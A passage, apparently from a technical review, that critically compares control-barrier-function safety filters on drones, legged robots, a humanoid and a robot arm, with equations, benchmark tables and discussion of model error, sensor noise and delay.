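A second test imitated a lost radio connection. The drone started at a height of 70 m and fell while the pilot sent no commands, reaching 60 km/h. The filter stopped it 1.8 m above the ground, 1.3 m above the lower limit of the box. In a simulation without drag, the drone reached 70 km/h, which an object in free fall reaches after about 19 m. If it had fallen freely for all 70 m, it would have exceeded 130 km/h, so the filter probably began to add thrust high above the ground.

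Four other recorded flights approached a boundary two to four times each. The drone never left the box, and λ never reached zero, so the pilot always had some control. Simulated and real flights were similar, which is good evidence that the simple model captures how the drone brakes. But in the horizontal test, the simulated drone came within 12 cm of the wall while the real drone stayed farther away, which may be partly due to the pilot. The recorded distances appear to come from the drone's own navigation unit. If so, a position error would affect the filter and the record in the same way, so it would not show up in the record.

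*Safe Drone Flight with Time-Varying Backup Controllers* (Singletary, Swann and colleagues, 2022) describes a later experiment in which the filter had worse data. Two smaller drones flew toward each other indoors. Each drone's filter ran at 100 Hz on the same type of microcontroller, but a motion-capture system supplied position measurements only 20 times a second, and the velocity data were very noisy. The new backup manoeuvre moves a drone out of the way before stopping it. In simulation, braking alone had left the two drones deadlocked.

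The real drones successfully repeated the simulated avoidance manoeuvre, with one change. In simulation, one drone climbed over the other, but on hardware it moved sideways so that its downward airflow would disturb the other less. The model does not include this airflow, so the designers had to recognise the hazard themselves. The proof also requires each drone to know the other's state and planned manoeuvre.

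*"Provably Safe" in the Wild* describes 16 outdoor tests of a quadrotor that estimated its state from camera images and used a conventional barrier filter. The quadrotor failed to maintain safety in four of them. The filters, drones and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison with the racing drone, but the failures are a reason not to generalise from its clean record to robots with less reliable sensing.

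### How SAFTER turns a laser scan into one condition

SAFTER, which Cinun and Hu published in October 2026, combines a backup filter with a policy trained by reinforcement learning. It runs on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot about 70 cm long. Ten times a second, this policy sends a forward speed, a sideways speed and a turning rate to a separate walking policy, which does not change during training.

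The filter begins with 120 LiDAR rays spread evenly around the robot, and each ray that hits something gives one obstacle point. The filter represents the robot as an ellipse that extends 24 cm beyond the body at the front and sides, and every obstacle point must stay outside the ellipse.

The backup manoeuvre is to stop. In the model, the commanded speeds then decay exponentially at a rate of 8 per second. The filter predicts the robot's position at 20 future times, 0.2 s apart, and checks the obstacle points at each one, which gives up to 2,400 margins. At the end of the manoeuvre, the obstacle points must also lie outside a larger ellipse that extends another 60 cm in each direction. A further condition ensures that any remaining motion is too slow to bring the robot into contact.

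The four-second prediction is less demanding than it sounds because the modelled robot is almost stationary for most of it. From 2 m/s, the robot stops within 25 cm and covers 20 cm of that before the first future sample. By the third sample, at 0.6 s, it is within 2 mm of its final position, so most of the 2,400 margins check almost the same place.

Cinun and Hu merge all the margins c₁, c₂, … into one with a smooth version of the minimum:

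$$h=-\frac{1}{\kappa}\log\sum_i e^{-\kappa c_i}.$$

The result, h, is never larger than the smallest margin, so if h is non-negative, every margin is too. This makes the filter somewhat more cautious than necessary, because with about 2,760 current, future and final margins and κ = 50, h can be up to 0.16 below the true minimum. For the robot's current shape, that is like enlarging the ellipse by up to 8%. The filter then merges in the command limits in the same way.

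A single margin gives a single barrier condition, which the filter can write as a·û + b ≥ 0. Here û is an internal command that the robot's commanded velocity follows with a short lag. If the policy's choice û₀ violates the condition, the smallest correction that satisfies it is

$$\hat u=\hat u_0+a^{\top}\,\frac{\max\{0,\,-(a\hat u_0+b)\}}{\|a\|^2}.$$

This takes a few multiplications. If a is zero, the command has no immediate effect on the margin, and the formula does not apply.

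### Only the correction takes less than a millisecond

Cinun and Hu timed three versions of the filter on an RTX 4090, a desktop graphics card, and averaged each over 300 calls. The versions use the same simulated recovery but differ in how they turn its margins into a command.

| Version | Correction | Total for one state | Total for 100 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| QP with separate conditions | 28.4 ms | 30.5 ms | 2,505 ms |
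| QP with one merged condition | 3.3 ms | 5.7 ms | 7.1 ms |
| SAFTER's formula | 0.10 ms | 2.5 ms | 2.5 ms |

The formula takes only about 4% of SAFTER's total computation time. Most of the rest is spent simulating the recovery and calculating the margins and their gradients. Most of the speedup for a single state comes from merging the conditions, which cuts the time from 30.5 to 5.7 ms. Replacing the solver with the formula saves another 3.2 ms.

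SAFTER takes 2.5 ms whether it handles one state or 100, which suggests that most of this time is fixed overhead from running many small operations on a graphics processor. Better-organised code might therefore bring it below a millisecond. Cinun and Hu give no timing for the Go2's own computer.

### Results on simulated and real maps

The policy trained on five simulated maps with round obstacles. Cinun and Hu then tested it on three unfamiliar simulated maps for 500 episodes each. The first keeps the rows of obstacles from training but has more of them and swaps the start and goal areas. The second narrows the passages between the rows. The third has obstacles of different sizes, including a square one, and even narrower gaps. The real tests used two arrangements of obstacles, with 30 trials on each.

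| Method | Simulated, small change | Simulated, medium change | Simulated, large change | Real map 1 | Real map 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety filter | 34.2% | 20.8% | 17.4% | 10.0% | 0% |
| SEA-Nav, a learned navigation method | 93.8% | 50.6% | 0% | 56.7% | 13.3% |
| CBF-RL, a barrier filter with a matching reward | 61.2% | 46.2% | 31.0% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Formula-based filter, current clearance only | 69.0% | 48.4% | 33.8% | 56.7% | 16.7% |
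| QP with one merged condition | 99.4% | 75.0% | 67.4% | not tested | not tested |
| SAFTER | 98.8% | 88.6% | 61.4% | 73.3% | 76.7% |

The figures are the share of runs in which the robot reached its goal. In simulation, the two methods that predict a recovery did much better than the filter that checks only current clearance, which supports the case for backup filters. On the first real map, SAFTER succeeded in 22 trials and CBF-RL in 19, a difference that could easily be due to chance with so few trials. On the second, SAFTER succeeded in 23 trials and the next best method in five, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

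The real success rates fall between SAFTER's results on the second and third simulated maps, but this does not show how well the policy transfers from simulation. The real maps have different layouts, so differences in success rate reflect both the change of robot and the change of map. Separating the two effects would require running the same policy on the real maps and on simulated copies of them.

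The table also gives little evidence about safety on the real robot. In simulation, Cinun and Hu separate collisions and falls from episodes that run out of time, but for the real trials they report only successes. In the 15 unsuccessful SAFTER trials, the robot could have collided every time or stopped in front of an obstacle every time, and those would be very different results for a safety filter.

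SAFTER was also slow. On the first unfamiliar map, successful simulated runs took 31 s on average, against 14 s for SEA-Nav, and the robot averaged only about 0.4 m/s although its limit was 2 m/s. At 0.4 m/s, it travels 4 cm in 100 ms, so these runs barely test how well the filter handles delay.

### The robot in the theorem and the robot on the floor

Cinun and Hu prove their theorem for a simplified, legless model of the robot, so they have to assume the walking policy follows commands well enough for that model to hold.

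The filter takes the robot's current velocity from the last command it sent, not from a measurement. If the command has dropped to 0.5 m/s while the robot is still moving at 1.5 m/s, the model predicts a stop in about 6 cm, although by its own rule a robot moving at 1.5 m/s needs 19 cm. The rule also underestimates stopping distance at high speed. Stopping from 2 m/s as the model assumes requires an initial deceleration of 16 m/s², more than the grip of rubber feet on most floors allows. A robot that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 40 cm to stop from that speed, instead of the predicted 25 cm.

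The large ellipse at the end of the manoeuvre leaves plenty of room for errors of this size, but it is too wide for narrow passages. It extends 0.99 m to each side of the robot's centre, so the robot, which is only 31 cm wide, can't pass between two obstacles less than about 2 m apart without leaving the set that the theorem covers. In a narrower gap, the filter still acts to increase the margin, but safety is no longer guaranteed. This may explain some of the failures on the simulated maps with tighter gaps.

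The theorem also doesn't account for the 20 cm that a robot moving at 2 m/s travels between decisions, or for collisions between the sampled points of the recovery. After the correction, the software clips any command that exceeds the robot's limits, and the clipped command may no longer satisfy the barrier condition.

The filter treats the obstacle points as fixed during each calculation, so its guarantee doesn't cover moving obstacles. It also doesn't cover objects hidden from the LiDAR or arbitrary measurement noise. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (Kim, Fradi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much assuming fixed obstacles can reduce safety. In its simulations, a Unitree Go1, a similar four-legged robot, faced scenes where a ceiling fixture fell or objects toppled into its path. A backup filter that used only the objects' current positions and shapes was safe in 43.3% of episodes, compared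 with 99.3% for one that also predicted their motion. The scenes were difficult by design, so 43.3% is not an estimate for an ordinary room.

Researchers in this field often use simplified models because the full motion of a walking robot is hard to analyse. In *Gameplay Filters*, Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2025) argue that existing filters for legged robots tend to restrict agility too much and can still fail when something disturbs the robot.

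### The same filter with a worse policy

The ablations, in which Cinun and Hu removed or changed one part of SAFTER at a time, give the clearest evidence of how much protection the filter provides. Like PS2-RL, SAFTER trains its policy through the filter's correction. If the robot is heading diagonally into a wall, for example, the filter removes the excess motion toward the wall. Proposing to walk into the wall slightly harder then makes no difference to the corrected command, but proposing to walk faster along the wall does. The exact derivative of the correction captures this:

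$$\frac{\partial \hat u}{\partial \hat u_0}=I-\frac{a^{\top}a}{\|a\|^2}.$$

Cinun and Hu trained a second policy with this derivative replaced by the identity matrix I. The training algorithm then treats every change in the proposed command as if it reached the robot unaltered. The filter still uses the same formula to correct commands in training and testing, so only the learned policy differs.

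| Simulated map | Success with exact derivative | Success with identity matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Small change | 98.8% | 89.8% |
| Medium change | 88.6% | 41.6% |
| Large change | 61.4% | 6.2% |

This shows that training through the correction helps a great deal, but that the filter does not make the simulated robot safe by itself. If the theorem covered this robot and its starting states, a bad policy would leave it stuck in front of obstacles until time ran out. Instead, on the map with the largest change, the second policy never timed out, and 93.8% of its episodes ended in a collision, a fall or contact with the boundary wall. In a simulator that matched its model, PS2-RL's filter kept even a policy trained without the filter safe in every episode.

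On maps like those in training, SAFTER's policy reached the goal in 95.1% of episodes without the filter and 99.7% with it, which also suggests that the policy had learned to avoid most collisions on its own. PS2-RL's quadrotor, by contrast, relied completely on its filter.

Cinun and Hu also tested the small penalty that SAFTER's policy receives during training whenever the filter changes its command. Removing the penalty lowered success from 98.8% to 95.6% on the easiest map, but raised it from 88.6% to 94.4% on the map with a medium change and from 61.4% to 76.2% on the one with a large change. The penalty encourages the policy to avoid interventions on familiar maps, which seems to help less when the layout is new.

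## Acc-CBF-QP: joint limits on a robot arm and a humanoid

Acc-CBF-QP limits the position, speed and torque of every joint and stops the robot's body parts from hitting each other. *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (July 2026) tests the filter on a seven-joint Kinova Gen3 arm and a 19-joint Unitree H1 humanoid, both physical robots running policies trained by reinforcement learning. The filter eliminated violations on the arm. On the humanoid it cut them from 10.04 to 0.80 per second, but nearly all of that drop was in torque violations, and joints exceeded their speed limits almost as often as before.

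Joint sensors measure the positions and speeds that the filter limits, so it doesn't need to detect obstacles and avoids the slow LiDAR and camera processing that delays other filters. The main remaining sources of error are the robot model and ground forces.

### Why the limits are on acceleration

The position q of a joint, like the braking robot's distance from the wall, has to be differentiated twice before the command appears, so the filter writes its limits on acceleration. Morton, Mohnot and Pavone (2026), in *Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots*, describe the usual construction, which applies the barrier condition in two stages. For a joint approaching its upper limit, the simplest version is

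$$\ddot q\ \le\ \alpha_1\alpha_2\,(q_{\max}-q)-(\alpha_1+\alpha_2)\,\dot q,$$

where α₁ and α₂ are positive constants. Suppose both are 10 per second and the joint is turning toward its limit at 0.5 rad/s. At 0.1 rad from the limit, it may hold its speed but not increase it. At 0.05 rad, it must slow down by at least 5 rad/s².

A speed limit needs only one differentiation and becomes q̈ ≤ α(q̇_max − q̇). Torque limits enter through the equation of motion, τ = Mq̈ + D, where M is the robot's inertia matrix and D combines gravity, velocity-dependent forces and an estimate of outside forces, such as the ground pushing on a foot. The second derivative of the distance between two body parts is also linear in q̈. Every limit is therefore a linear inequality in the joint accelerations, so one QP can enforce them all. The QP finds the accelerations, and the equation of motion converts them into torques.

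### Staying close to the policy's torques or its motion

The policies output target joint positions, which a standard control law turns into torques. If these torques would break a limit, the filter must change them, and the researchers compare two ways of measuring the change. TorqueTask keeps the torques as close as possible to the policy's. The Forward Dynamics Task (FDTask) calculates the accelerations that the policy's torques would produce and keeps the robot's accelerations as close as possible to those. The two give the same command when no limit is active.

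The FDTask and the TorqueTask differ because joints have different inertias. Suppose two joints, with inertias of 1 and 0.1 kg·m², must reduce their accelerations by a combined 10 rad/s² to avoid a collision. The FDTask takes 5 rad/s² from each, which changes the heavy joint's torque by 5 Nm. The TorqueTask takes 9.9 rad/s² from the light joint, which changes that joint's torque by about 1 Nm, and barely changes the heavy joint's acceleration. The TorqueTask therefore stays closer to the policy's torques, but it alters the shape of the motion more than the FDTask does.

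On the real H1, the TorqueTask changed the torques by 2.6 Nm on average and the FDTask by 12.4 Nm. The FDTask should have preserved the accelerations better, but its average deviation, which was 14% smaller in simulation, was only 0.9% smaller on the real robot. The researchers attribute this to model error, because the FDTask uses the inverse of M in its objective as well as in the constraints. The TorqueTask is the better choice for a robot whose model may be inaccurate.

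### Results on the arm

The arm's policy came from a public toolkit and had learned to reach target positions without any safety training. The policy ran at 100 Hz and the filter at 1,000 Hz. In the first test, the arm moved back and forth between two targets 20 cm apart for ten cycles, well within its limits. The filter had no measurable effect on the path, and a statistical test bounded any added deviation at 0.5 mm.

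The researchers then started the arm from the manufacturer's default pose, which the policy had not seen in training. Without the filter, the policy drove a joint past its limit and the arm shut itself down. With either version of the filter, the joint stayed within its limit. This demonstration is convincing, but it covers one scenario and tested only a position limit.

### Results on the humanoid

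The H1's walking policy had already learned to stay within position and torque limits and to keep its ankles apart, because training ended episodes early when the robot broke a limit. The policy controlled only the legs and ran at 40 Hz, while the filter ran at 400 Hz. On a laptop processor, the full control cycle averaged 0.348 ms with the TorqueTask and 0.360 ms with the FDTask, about 14% of the 2.5 ms available. A faster solver would not have let the filter run more often, because rates above 400 Hz caused delays in the robot's software interface.

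The researchers ran each version for about a minute with a commanded speed of zero, which made the robot step and drift instead of standing still. They counted violations across all joints and divided the total by the run time.

| Limit, real H1 | Violations per second, no filter | With TorqueTask | With FDTask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint position | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint speed | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
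| Self-collision | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint torque | 8.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10.04 | 0.80 | 1.32 |

Torque accounts for 97% of the improvement with the TorqueTask. Torque is the easiest quantity to limit, because the controller commands it directly. Clipping the policy's torques at the limit would probably have removed these violations too, but the researchers tested clipping only in simulation.

The results for speed limits are much weaker. The three rates correspond to about 63, 48 and 79 violations over a minute. Differences this small between single short runs could be chance, particularly if one bad step causes several violations, so the test doesn't show that either version helps.

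The paper doesn't report how large the remaining violations were, how long they lasted, or whether a joint that stays over its limit for ten control cycles counts as one violation or ten. Exceeding a joint's speed limit by 1% for a few milliseconds is probably harmless, while exceeding it by 50% might damage a gearbox, but both raise the count by the same amount.

In simulation, neither version of the filter had any violations. But the unfiltered policy never broke a speed limit there either, so the simulation didn't test the one limit that caused trouble on the real robot.

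### Survival times under aggressive commands

The researchers tested harder conditions only in simulation, because falls could damage the H1. They commanded a high walking speed and used a policy trained with smaller gaps between the ankles. They ran 200 trials of each controller from the same set of starting conditions. A trial ended when the robot fell, reached 60 seconds, or broke a limit by a set amount, such as 1° of joint position or 5% of joint speed.

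The unfiltered policy lasted a median of 2.59 s, and every trial ended in a violation. Joint limits accounted for 84% of the violations and collision limits for 16%. Clipping the torques made no difference. The median rose to 2.96 s with the FDTask and 3.10 s with the TorqueTask, and every filtered trial ended in a fall.

When the researchers let the unfiltered policy continue after violations, it kept the robot upright about as long as the filtered policies did. The filter helps a robot that shuts down when it breaks a limit, as the Kinova did, but the H1 would have fallen after about three seconds with or without it.

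On simulated uneven ground, the walking policy lasted a median of 10 to 11 s with or without the filter. The limits conflicted and left the QP with no solution at a rate of about 5% with the TorqueTask and 11% with the FDTask. The controller then either damped the joints or briefly returned to the policy's clipped torques. Falls ended 42% to 53% of the filtered trials. None of the trials with damping reached 60 s, so about half of the damping trials must have ended in a violation despite the filter.

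### Why the humanoid still broke its speed limits

The solver can't relax the QP's "hard" constraints, but they apply to the acceleration the model predicts, and the real joint may accelerate differently. The paper bounds how far a disturbance of limited size can push the robot past its limits, so violations on hardware don't contradict its theory. But nobody can check whether the violations stay within that bound without knowing their sizes.

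The researchers call the H1 a particularly challenging test because its model is inaccurate. Their controller includes an observer that compares the robot's measured motion with the motion the model predicts and treats the difference as an outside force. They say it removes much of the effect of model error. But the observer smooths its estimate, so it probably lags when a foot strikes the ground, which could explain the remaining violations. If its time constant were 10 ms, for example, it would have registered only 63% of a new force after 10 ms, or four control cycles.

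This lag is a plausible cause, but a faster observer might not be enough. In *Impact-Aware Task-Space Quadratic-Programming Control*, Wang, Dehio and colleagues (2020) note that impacts last milliseconds or less, usually too short for a controller to react. In their model, an impact makes joint speeds jump but leaves joint positions unchanged. This matches the H1 results, where the filter eliminated position violations but not speed violations. If a foot strike accelerates a joint at 400 rad/s² for 2 ms, the joint's speed rises by 0.8 rad/s, possibly before the filter's next check. The only way to prevent such a violation is to slow the joint before the foot lands. Wang and colleagues do this by predicting the jump and adding it to the QP's constraints, a method they tested on an HRP-4 humanoid.

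Foot strikes can't fully explain the speed violations, because the simulated H1 also had them and never broke a speed limit. Either the real strikes were harsher or something else about the real robot made them worse. The most obvious candidate is model error. The manufacturer's model of the H1 was wrong by more than 8 kg, over a tenth of the robot's weight, and the researchers corrected it only approximately. The observer can compensate for a steady error because it treats missing mass as an outside force. It can't adjust fast enough when the error changes suddenly, as it does when weight shifts from one leg to the other. Model error and impacts probably caused the violations together, though the experiment doesn't test this.

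Morton and colleagues provide some evidence that a humanoid can break limits without a foot strike. Their filter had to stop a Unitree G1's hand above a table during a fast chopping motion while both feet stayed on the floor. It succeeded in a simulator that matched its model, but on the real robot the hand went slightly past the limit. They name delay, sensor noise and model error as the main differences from simulation. Unlike Acc-CBF-QP, their QP can relax its constraints with a penalty, which could also have contributed.

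Conflicting constraints are an unlikely cause on the H1, because the QP solver failed to find a solution only on the simulated uneven ground. Such conflicts can arise when a joint moves too fast for its motor to stop it before the limit. Some controllers avoid them by allowing only accelerations that leave the joint able to stop in time. However, *VRA* (2026) notes that these methods often assume fixed acceleration limits, while a real motor's limit depends on its voltage.

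Delay probably matters mostly because of impacts. At 400 rad/s², a joint gains 1 rad/s in the 2.5 ms between checks, and 0.14 rad/s in the 0.35 ms that the filter takes to compute. In smooth motion at 20 rad/s², it gains only 0.05 and 0.007 rad/s over the same intervals.

The H1 also accepts only position targets, so the controller has to convert the desired torque into a target that makes the robot's internal control loop produce it. The conversion is exact for the joint position and speed just measured, but the internal loop may produce a different torque as the joint moves.

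These problems affect the arm less. It is bolted down, nothing struck it during the tests, and it has torque sensors in its joints. It also uses the torque controller from *Demonstrating a Control Framework for Physical Human-Robot Interaction Toward Industrial Applications* (Muraccioli, Celerier and colleagues, 2025), which corrects for friction and measured torque errors at 1,000 Hz. But the tests also differed. The arm's hard test pushed it toward a position limit, and the filter enforced position limits on the humanoid too. To find out whether the arm is better at respecting speed limits, the researchers would have to push it toward one.

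Another possible cause of the FDTask's higher count is that larger corrections disturb the policy itself. *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (Mohnot, Helten and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding a filter to an already trained humanoid policy can unsettle the robot's movements.

### A humanoid filter with a margin for model error

Another way to handle a wrong model is to leave room for the error instead of estimating it. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots* (Lee, Park and colleagues, May 2026) does this on TOCABI, a humanoid 1.8 m tall and weighing about 100 kg. The robot uses conventional planning and control with no learned policy. One stage calculates joint speeds for the task, the filter adjusts them, and a second QP finds torques that follow the adjusted speeds and keep the feet planted. The loop runs at 2,000 Hz.

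The filter uses a very simple model in which each joint moves at the commanded speed plus an unknown error. That error covers wrong masses, imperfect tracking and outside pushes. For a joint approaching its upper limit, the input-to-state safe condition becomes

$$\dot q\ \le\ \alpha\,(q_{\max}-q)-\frac{1}{\varepsilon}.$$

Without disturbances, this stops the joint 1/(αε) before its limit. With α = 10 and ε = 10, the margin is 0.01 rad, or about 0.6°. Lowering either constant increases the margin.

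The strongest evidence that this helps with model error comes from simulation. Lee and colleagues made the simulated robot's links 20% heavier than in the controller's model and had its hands follow circles that would make them hit its torso. Ordinary barrier filters on joint speeds and on accelerations each left about half of the collisions. The new filter prevented all of them with ε = 10 and α up to 30. With larger α, the commands began to jitter and collisions returned. The acceleration filter resembles Acc-CBF-QP but lacks its observer, which corrects for model error, so the comparison doesn't show how Acc-CBF-QP would perform.

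In simulation, the filter also kept the robot's feet apart during sideways steps that would otherwise have made them collide. The two physical tests involved no walking. In one, TOCABI balanced on one leg while the filter kept each hand within 62 cm of its shoulder. In the other, a person remotely controlled the robot's hand near a box. The controller's model of the robot was 6 kg too light, an error of about 6%.

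With ε = 30, the hand stayed clear of the box's safety zone on all four approaches. With ε = 50, it entered the zone on all three approaches, by up to 8 cm. The zone is a sphere larger than the box, so the hand may not have touched the box.

The theory doesn't guarantee that the hand will stay out of the zone at ε = 30, because it permits a deviation proportional to ε. If the 8 cm deviation was within the bound for ε = 50, the bound for ε = 30 is at least 4.8 cm, assuming the same disturbance and α. Lee and colleagues tuned ε without measuring the disturbance, so the four successful approaches are evidence that the setting worked in that task. A larger disturbance could still push the hand into the zone. Their filter also doesn't limit joint speed, so these tests can't show whether a margin would have prevented the H1's remaining violations.

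## Barrier filters under sensor noise and model error: a ground robot and two quadcopters

In theory, a barrier filter keeps the barrier's value h from ever falling below zero. In *ORN-CBF* (Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig, 2025), h occasionally fell slightly below zero on a moving ground robot. The robot still completed all ten of its runs because the filter kept a small buffer around each obstacle. *Safety on the Fly* (Knoedler, So and colleagues, 2025) tested model error more directly by flying a quadcopter with and without an allowance for it. The quadcopter avoided an obstacle on all six test paths with the allowance and collided on all six without it.

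### Learning only the stopping distance

A robot that discovers obstacles as it moves needs a new barrier for every new map. The ideal one is the Hamilton–Jacobi value function, which gives the smallest distance to any obstacle along the safest path still available. Derajić and colleagues computed it for 20,000 training maps, at about 0.2 s per map on an RTX 3090. That is too slow for their simulated robot, which got a new map every 50 ms, so they trained a neural network to predict the function.

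The value function can never exceed the robot's current distance d to the nearest obstacle, so it can be written as

$$h = d - r,\qquad r\ge 0.$$

For the braking robot, r is the stopping distance v²/(2a), and the formula gives the same barrier as before. The filter reads d from the map, and the network supplies only r. The network's last layer can't output a negative number, and Derajić and colleagues prove that the filter therefore never counts a position inside a mapped obstacle as safe, however poorly the network is trained.

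The proof doesn't cover a network that underestimates r. Suppose the braking robot is moving at 2 m/s and needs 1 m to stop, but the network predicts 0.8 m. At 0.9 m from the wall, h is 0.1 m and the filter treats the robot as safe, although it can no longer avoid a crash. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026), a dissertation on this filter and its successors, acknowledges that whether the learned function satisfies the barrier condition is an empirical question.

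To save time, the method uses two networks. A large network processes each new map once and outputs the 3,601 weights of a small network, which the filter queries 200 times a second.

Each new map also replaces the barrier, so a proof about the old barrier doesn't show that the robot is inside the new safe region. The ground robot drives at a constant 1 m/s and turns at no more than 0.5 rad/s, so it needs about 2 m to turn away from a flat wall. Its map reaches 3 m in each direction. If the robot moves 5 cm between maps, a wall that appears at the edge is still at least 2.95 m away, which leaves almost a metre to spare. The robot can need more room to turn away from an inside corner. A box hidden behind a shelf can appear at any distance, and Derajić and colleagues leave that case out of scope.

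### Ten runs per method on the ground robot

The networks were trained only on maps from a simulated warehouse, and all computation ran on board. The nominal commands came from a model predictive control (MPC) planner, which optimises a short trajectory at every step and kept a minimum distance from obstacles. The experimenters compared this planner with two more advanced planners and two filters, testing each method on ten random arrangements of fixed obstacles.

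| Method | Runs completed |
|---|---|
| MPC planner with distance limits | 2 of 10 |
| MPC planner with barrier conditions | 4 of 10 |
| MPC planner with a learned reachability constraint | 7 of 10 |
| First planner plus ORN-CBF | 10 of 10 |
| First planner plus a filter that predicts h directly | 10 of 10 |

Adding the filter to the first planner raised its score from 2 to 10, far too large a change to be chance. The gap between 7 and 10 could be chance. Even with no failures in ten runs, the true failure rate could be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). The filter that predicts h directly has no guarantee about mapped obstacles and did just as well, so these runs don't show that the guarantee made a practical difference.

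A larger simulated test suggests that ORN-CBF does sometimes fail. It reached the goal in 91.5% of 200 quadcopter flights among cylindrical obstacles like those in training. The other flights ended in a collision or ran out of time. A conventional barrier filter tuned by hand reached the goal in 58.5%.

### What a negative barrier value means

A negative h on a robot shows that at least one of the theorem's assumptions failed during the run. Derajić and colleagues attribute the negative values to model mismatch and measurement noise. The learned barrier could also have been wrong, and the filter holds each command for 5 ms without checking it. The deployed QP also has a slack variable, so the solver may have violated the barrier condition. One plot of h isn't enough to tell these causes apart.

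While h is negative, the robot is outside the set the theorem covers, so the theorem does not apply. The buffer still protects the robot, because it makes every obstacle larger on the map than in reality. Suppose the buffer is 10 cm and h falls to −3 cm. Since r is never negative, d is at least h, so the robot is at most 3 cm inside the buffer and at least 7 cm from the real obstacle. This holds even if the network's prediction is poor, provided that the map and the robot's position are right.

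But it describes only the present moment. If h were the exact value function, a value of −3 cm would mean that even the best manoeuvre would take the robot 3 cm into the buffer. If the network underestimates r, the robot may go deeper.

The filter also can't always raise h once it is negative, although the barrier condition requires it to. With the ground robot's setting, α(h) = 2.6h, an h of −3 cm would have to rise at 7.8 cm/s or more. A robot that can only brake can't achieve this, because under full braking every centimetre it moves toward the wall also shortens its remaining stopping distance by a centimetre, so h stays constant. The slack variable lets the filter violate the condition, and the robot stops 3 cm inside the buffer. If its brakes are weaker than the model assumes, h falls further. The buffer therefore has to cover all the errors that accumulate during one approach, not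 just the largest.

On the ground robot, h soon became positive again. The robot may have turned away from the obstacle, or the negative reading may have been wrong. A range error of 3 cm can make h appear to be −3 cm when it is really zero, or zero when it is really −3 cm, so even a plot that never goes negative doesn't prove safety.

A disturbance-robust condition like the one described earlier would give a provable lower limit for h, but it requires a bound on the error. ORN-CBF assumes an exact model and an exact state. Its buffer was large enough in ten runs, but this was observed rather than proven.

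### A quadcopter with four distance sensors

Derajić and colleagues also flew the filter on a Crazyflie, a palm-sized quadcopter with only four laser distance sensors. SAFTER's walking robot, by comparison, gets 120 distances from each scan. The quadcopter rotated constantly so that its beams swept the surroundings and gradually filled in a map.

The map updated only 10 times a second, and the computation ran on a separate computer. At 2 m/s, the highest speed in the filter's model, the quadcopter would cover 20 cm between maps, and some of the distances in each map would already be more than 0.1 s old. The model assumes the quadcopter can brake at 1 m/s², so it would need 2 m to stop from that speed, and a map reaching 3 m still leaves some margin.

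A linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard feedback controller, steered the quadcopter toward its goal without any information about obstacles, so every avoidance manoeuvre came from the filter. The quadcopter avoided the obstacles, but Derajić describes the flights as a demonstration, and they don't establish a success rate.

### Pedestrians and moving drones

The October 2026 dissertation extends the approach to moving obstacles. Its CN-CBF filter uses a network trained on one robot and one obstacle at a time. In the pedestrian training data, the opponent can walk at up to 1.2 m/s and turn by up to 20 degrees a second. The filter runs the network once for each person it detects and merges the results with a smooth minimum, as SAFTER does with its margins.

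The merged value is never higher than the value for any one pedestrian, so the filter can't classify a collision with a detected person as safe. But a robot that can avoid each person separately can't always avoid them all. If one approaches from the left and another from the right, turning to avoid the first may steer the robot into the second.

Merging can also push h below zero without any error. With the ground robot's settings, two pedestrians who each have a value of 17 cm produce a merged value of zero. If h is already close to zero, another person coming into view can make it negative.

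In simulated crowds of 5, 10 and 15 pedestrians who did not try to avoid the robot, CN-CBF completed about 95%, 92% and 82% of 100 runs. The best of four MPC planners completed 64% in the densest crowd. Some failures involved pedestrians who turned more sharply than the model allows.

The hardware evidence for CN-CBF is limited. Derajić plots one successful run of a wheeled delivery robot among pedestrians. In a single test with five other moving drones, a Crazyflie avoided a collision using CN-CBF but collided once with each of two conventional barrier filters. The filters received accurate positions for the other drones, so this test provides little evidence about sensor error.

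The dissertation's largest test with moving obstacles used another barrier, VertexCBF. In ten trials, one or two pedestrians deliberately crossed the delivery robot's path, and the robot avoided them every time. VertexCBF gets its training data by searching over sequences of extreme commands, such as full braking or a maximum-rate turn, so it doesn't need the Hamilton–Jacobi grid. Derajić used this method on simulated systems with up to 13 state variables.

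The resulting barrier is still an approximation. For the robot and pedestrian model, 0.16% of the states it classed as safe led to a violation in simulation. The model also assumes that pedestrians walk in a straight line, which is a stronger assumption than CN-CBF makes.

In these trials, h again fell slightly below zero as the pedestrians passed. Derajić suggests possible causes including wheel slip during turns, lag in the robot's speed controller, and noisy, delayed estimates of the pedestrians' positions. Training had used radii 5 cm larger than the real ones for the robot and the pedestrians, which left room for small errors.

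Derajić plots h for four hardware tests, and it dips below zero in all of them. In the plotted run of the simulated quadcopter, h stays positive. Small dips are therefore probably normal for filters of this kind on real robots.

### Estimating a barrier by simulating disturbances

The Robust Policy CBF (RPCBF) of Knoedler and colleagues needs no trained network. The designer chooses a recovery policy, and at every control step the filter simulates it from the current state, each time with a different sequence of disturbances. The barrier is the smallest clearance on any of the simulated paths:

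$$h(x)=\min_{i=1,\dots,N}\ \min_{0\le t\le T}\ c\big(x_i(t)\big).$$

Here c is the distance to the obstacle, x_i(t) is the path under the i-th disturbance sequence, N is the number of sequences and T is the horizon. The filter then calculates how h changes with the state and uses the result in an ordinary QP.

This gives a barrier for much the same reason as in backup filters. Suppose first that there are no disturbances and the simulation never ends. While the robot follows the recovery policy, the smallest clearance still ahead of it can't shrink, so it always has at least one command that doesn't reduce h.

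In practice, RPCBF can simulate the path only for a finite time. It relies on a long horizon, whereas backup filters require the path to end in a proven base set. Knoedler and colleagues prove that the finite-horizon version is still a valid barrier if the closest approach to the obstacle always comes before the simulation ends. On a simulated Segway without disturbances, the filter allowed unsafe paths with a 5 s horizon, but 10 s was enough.

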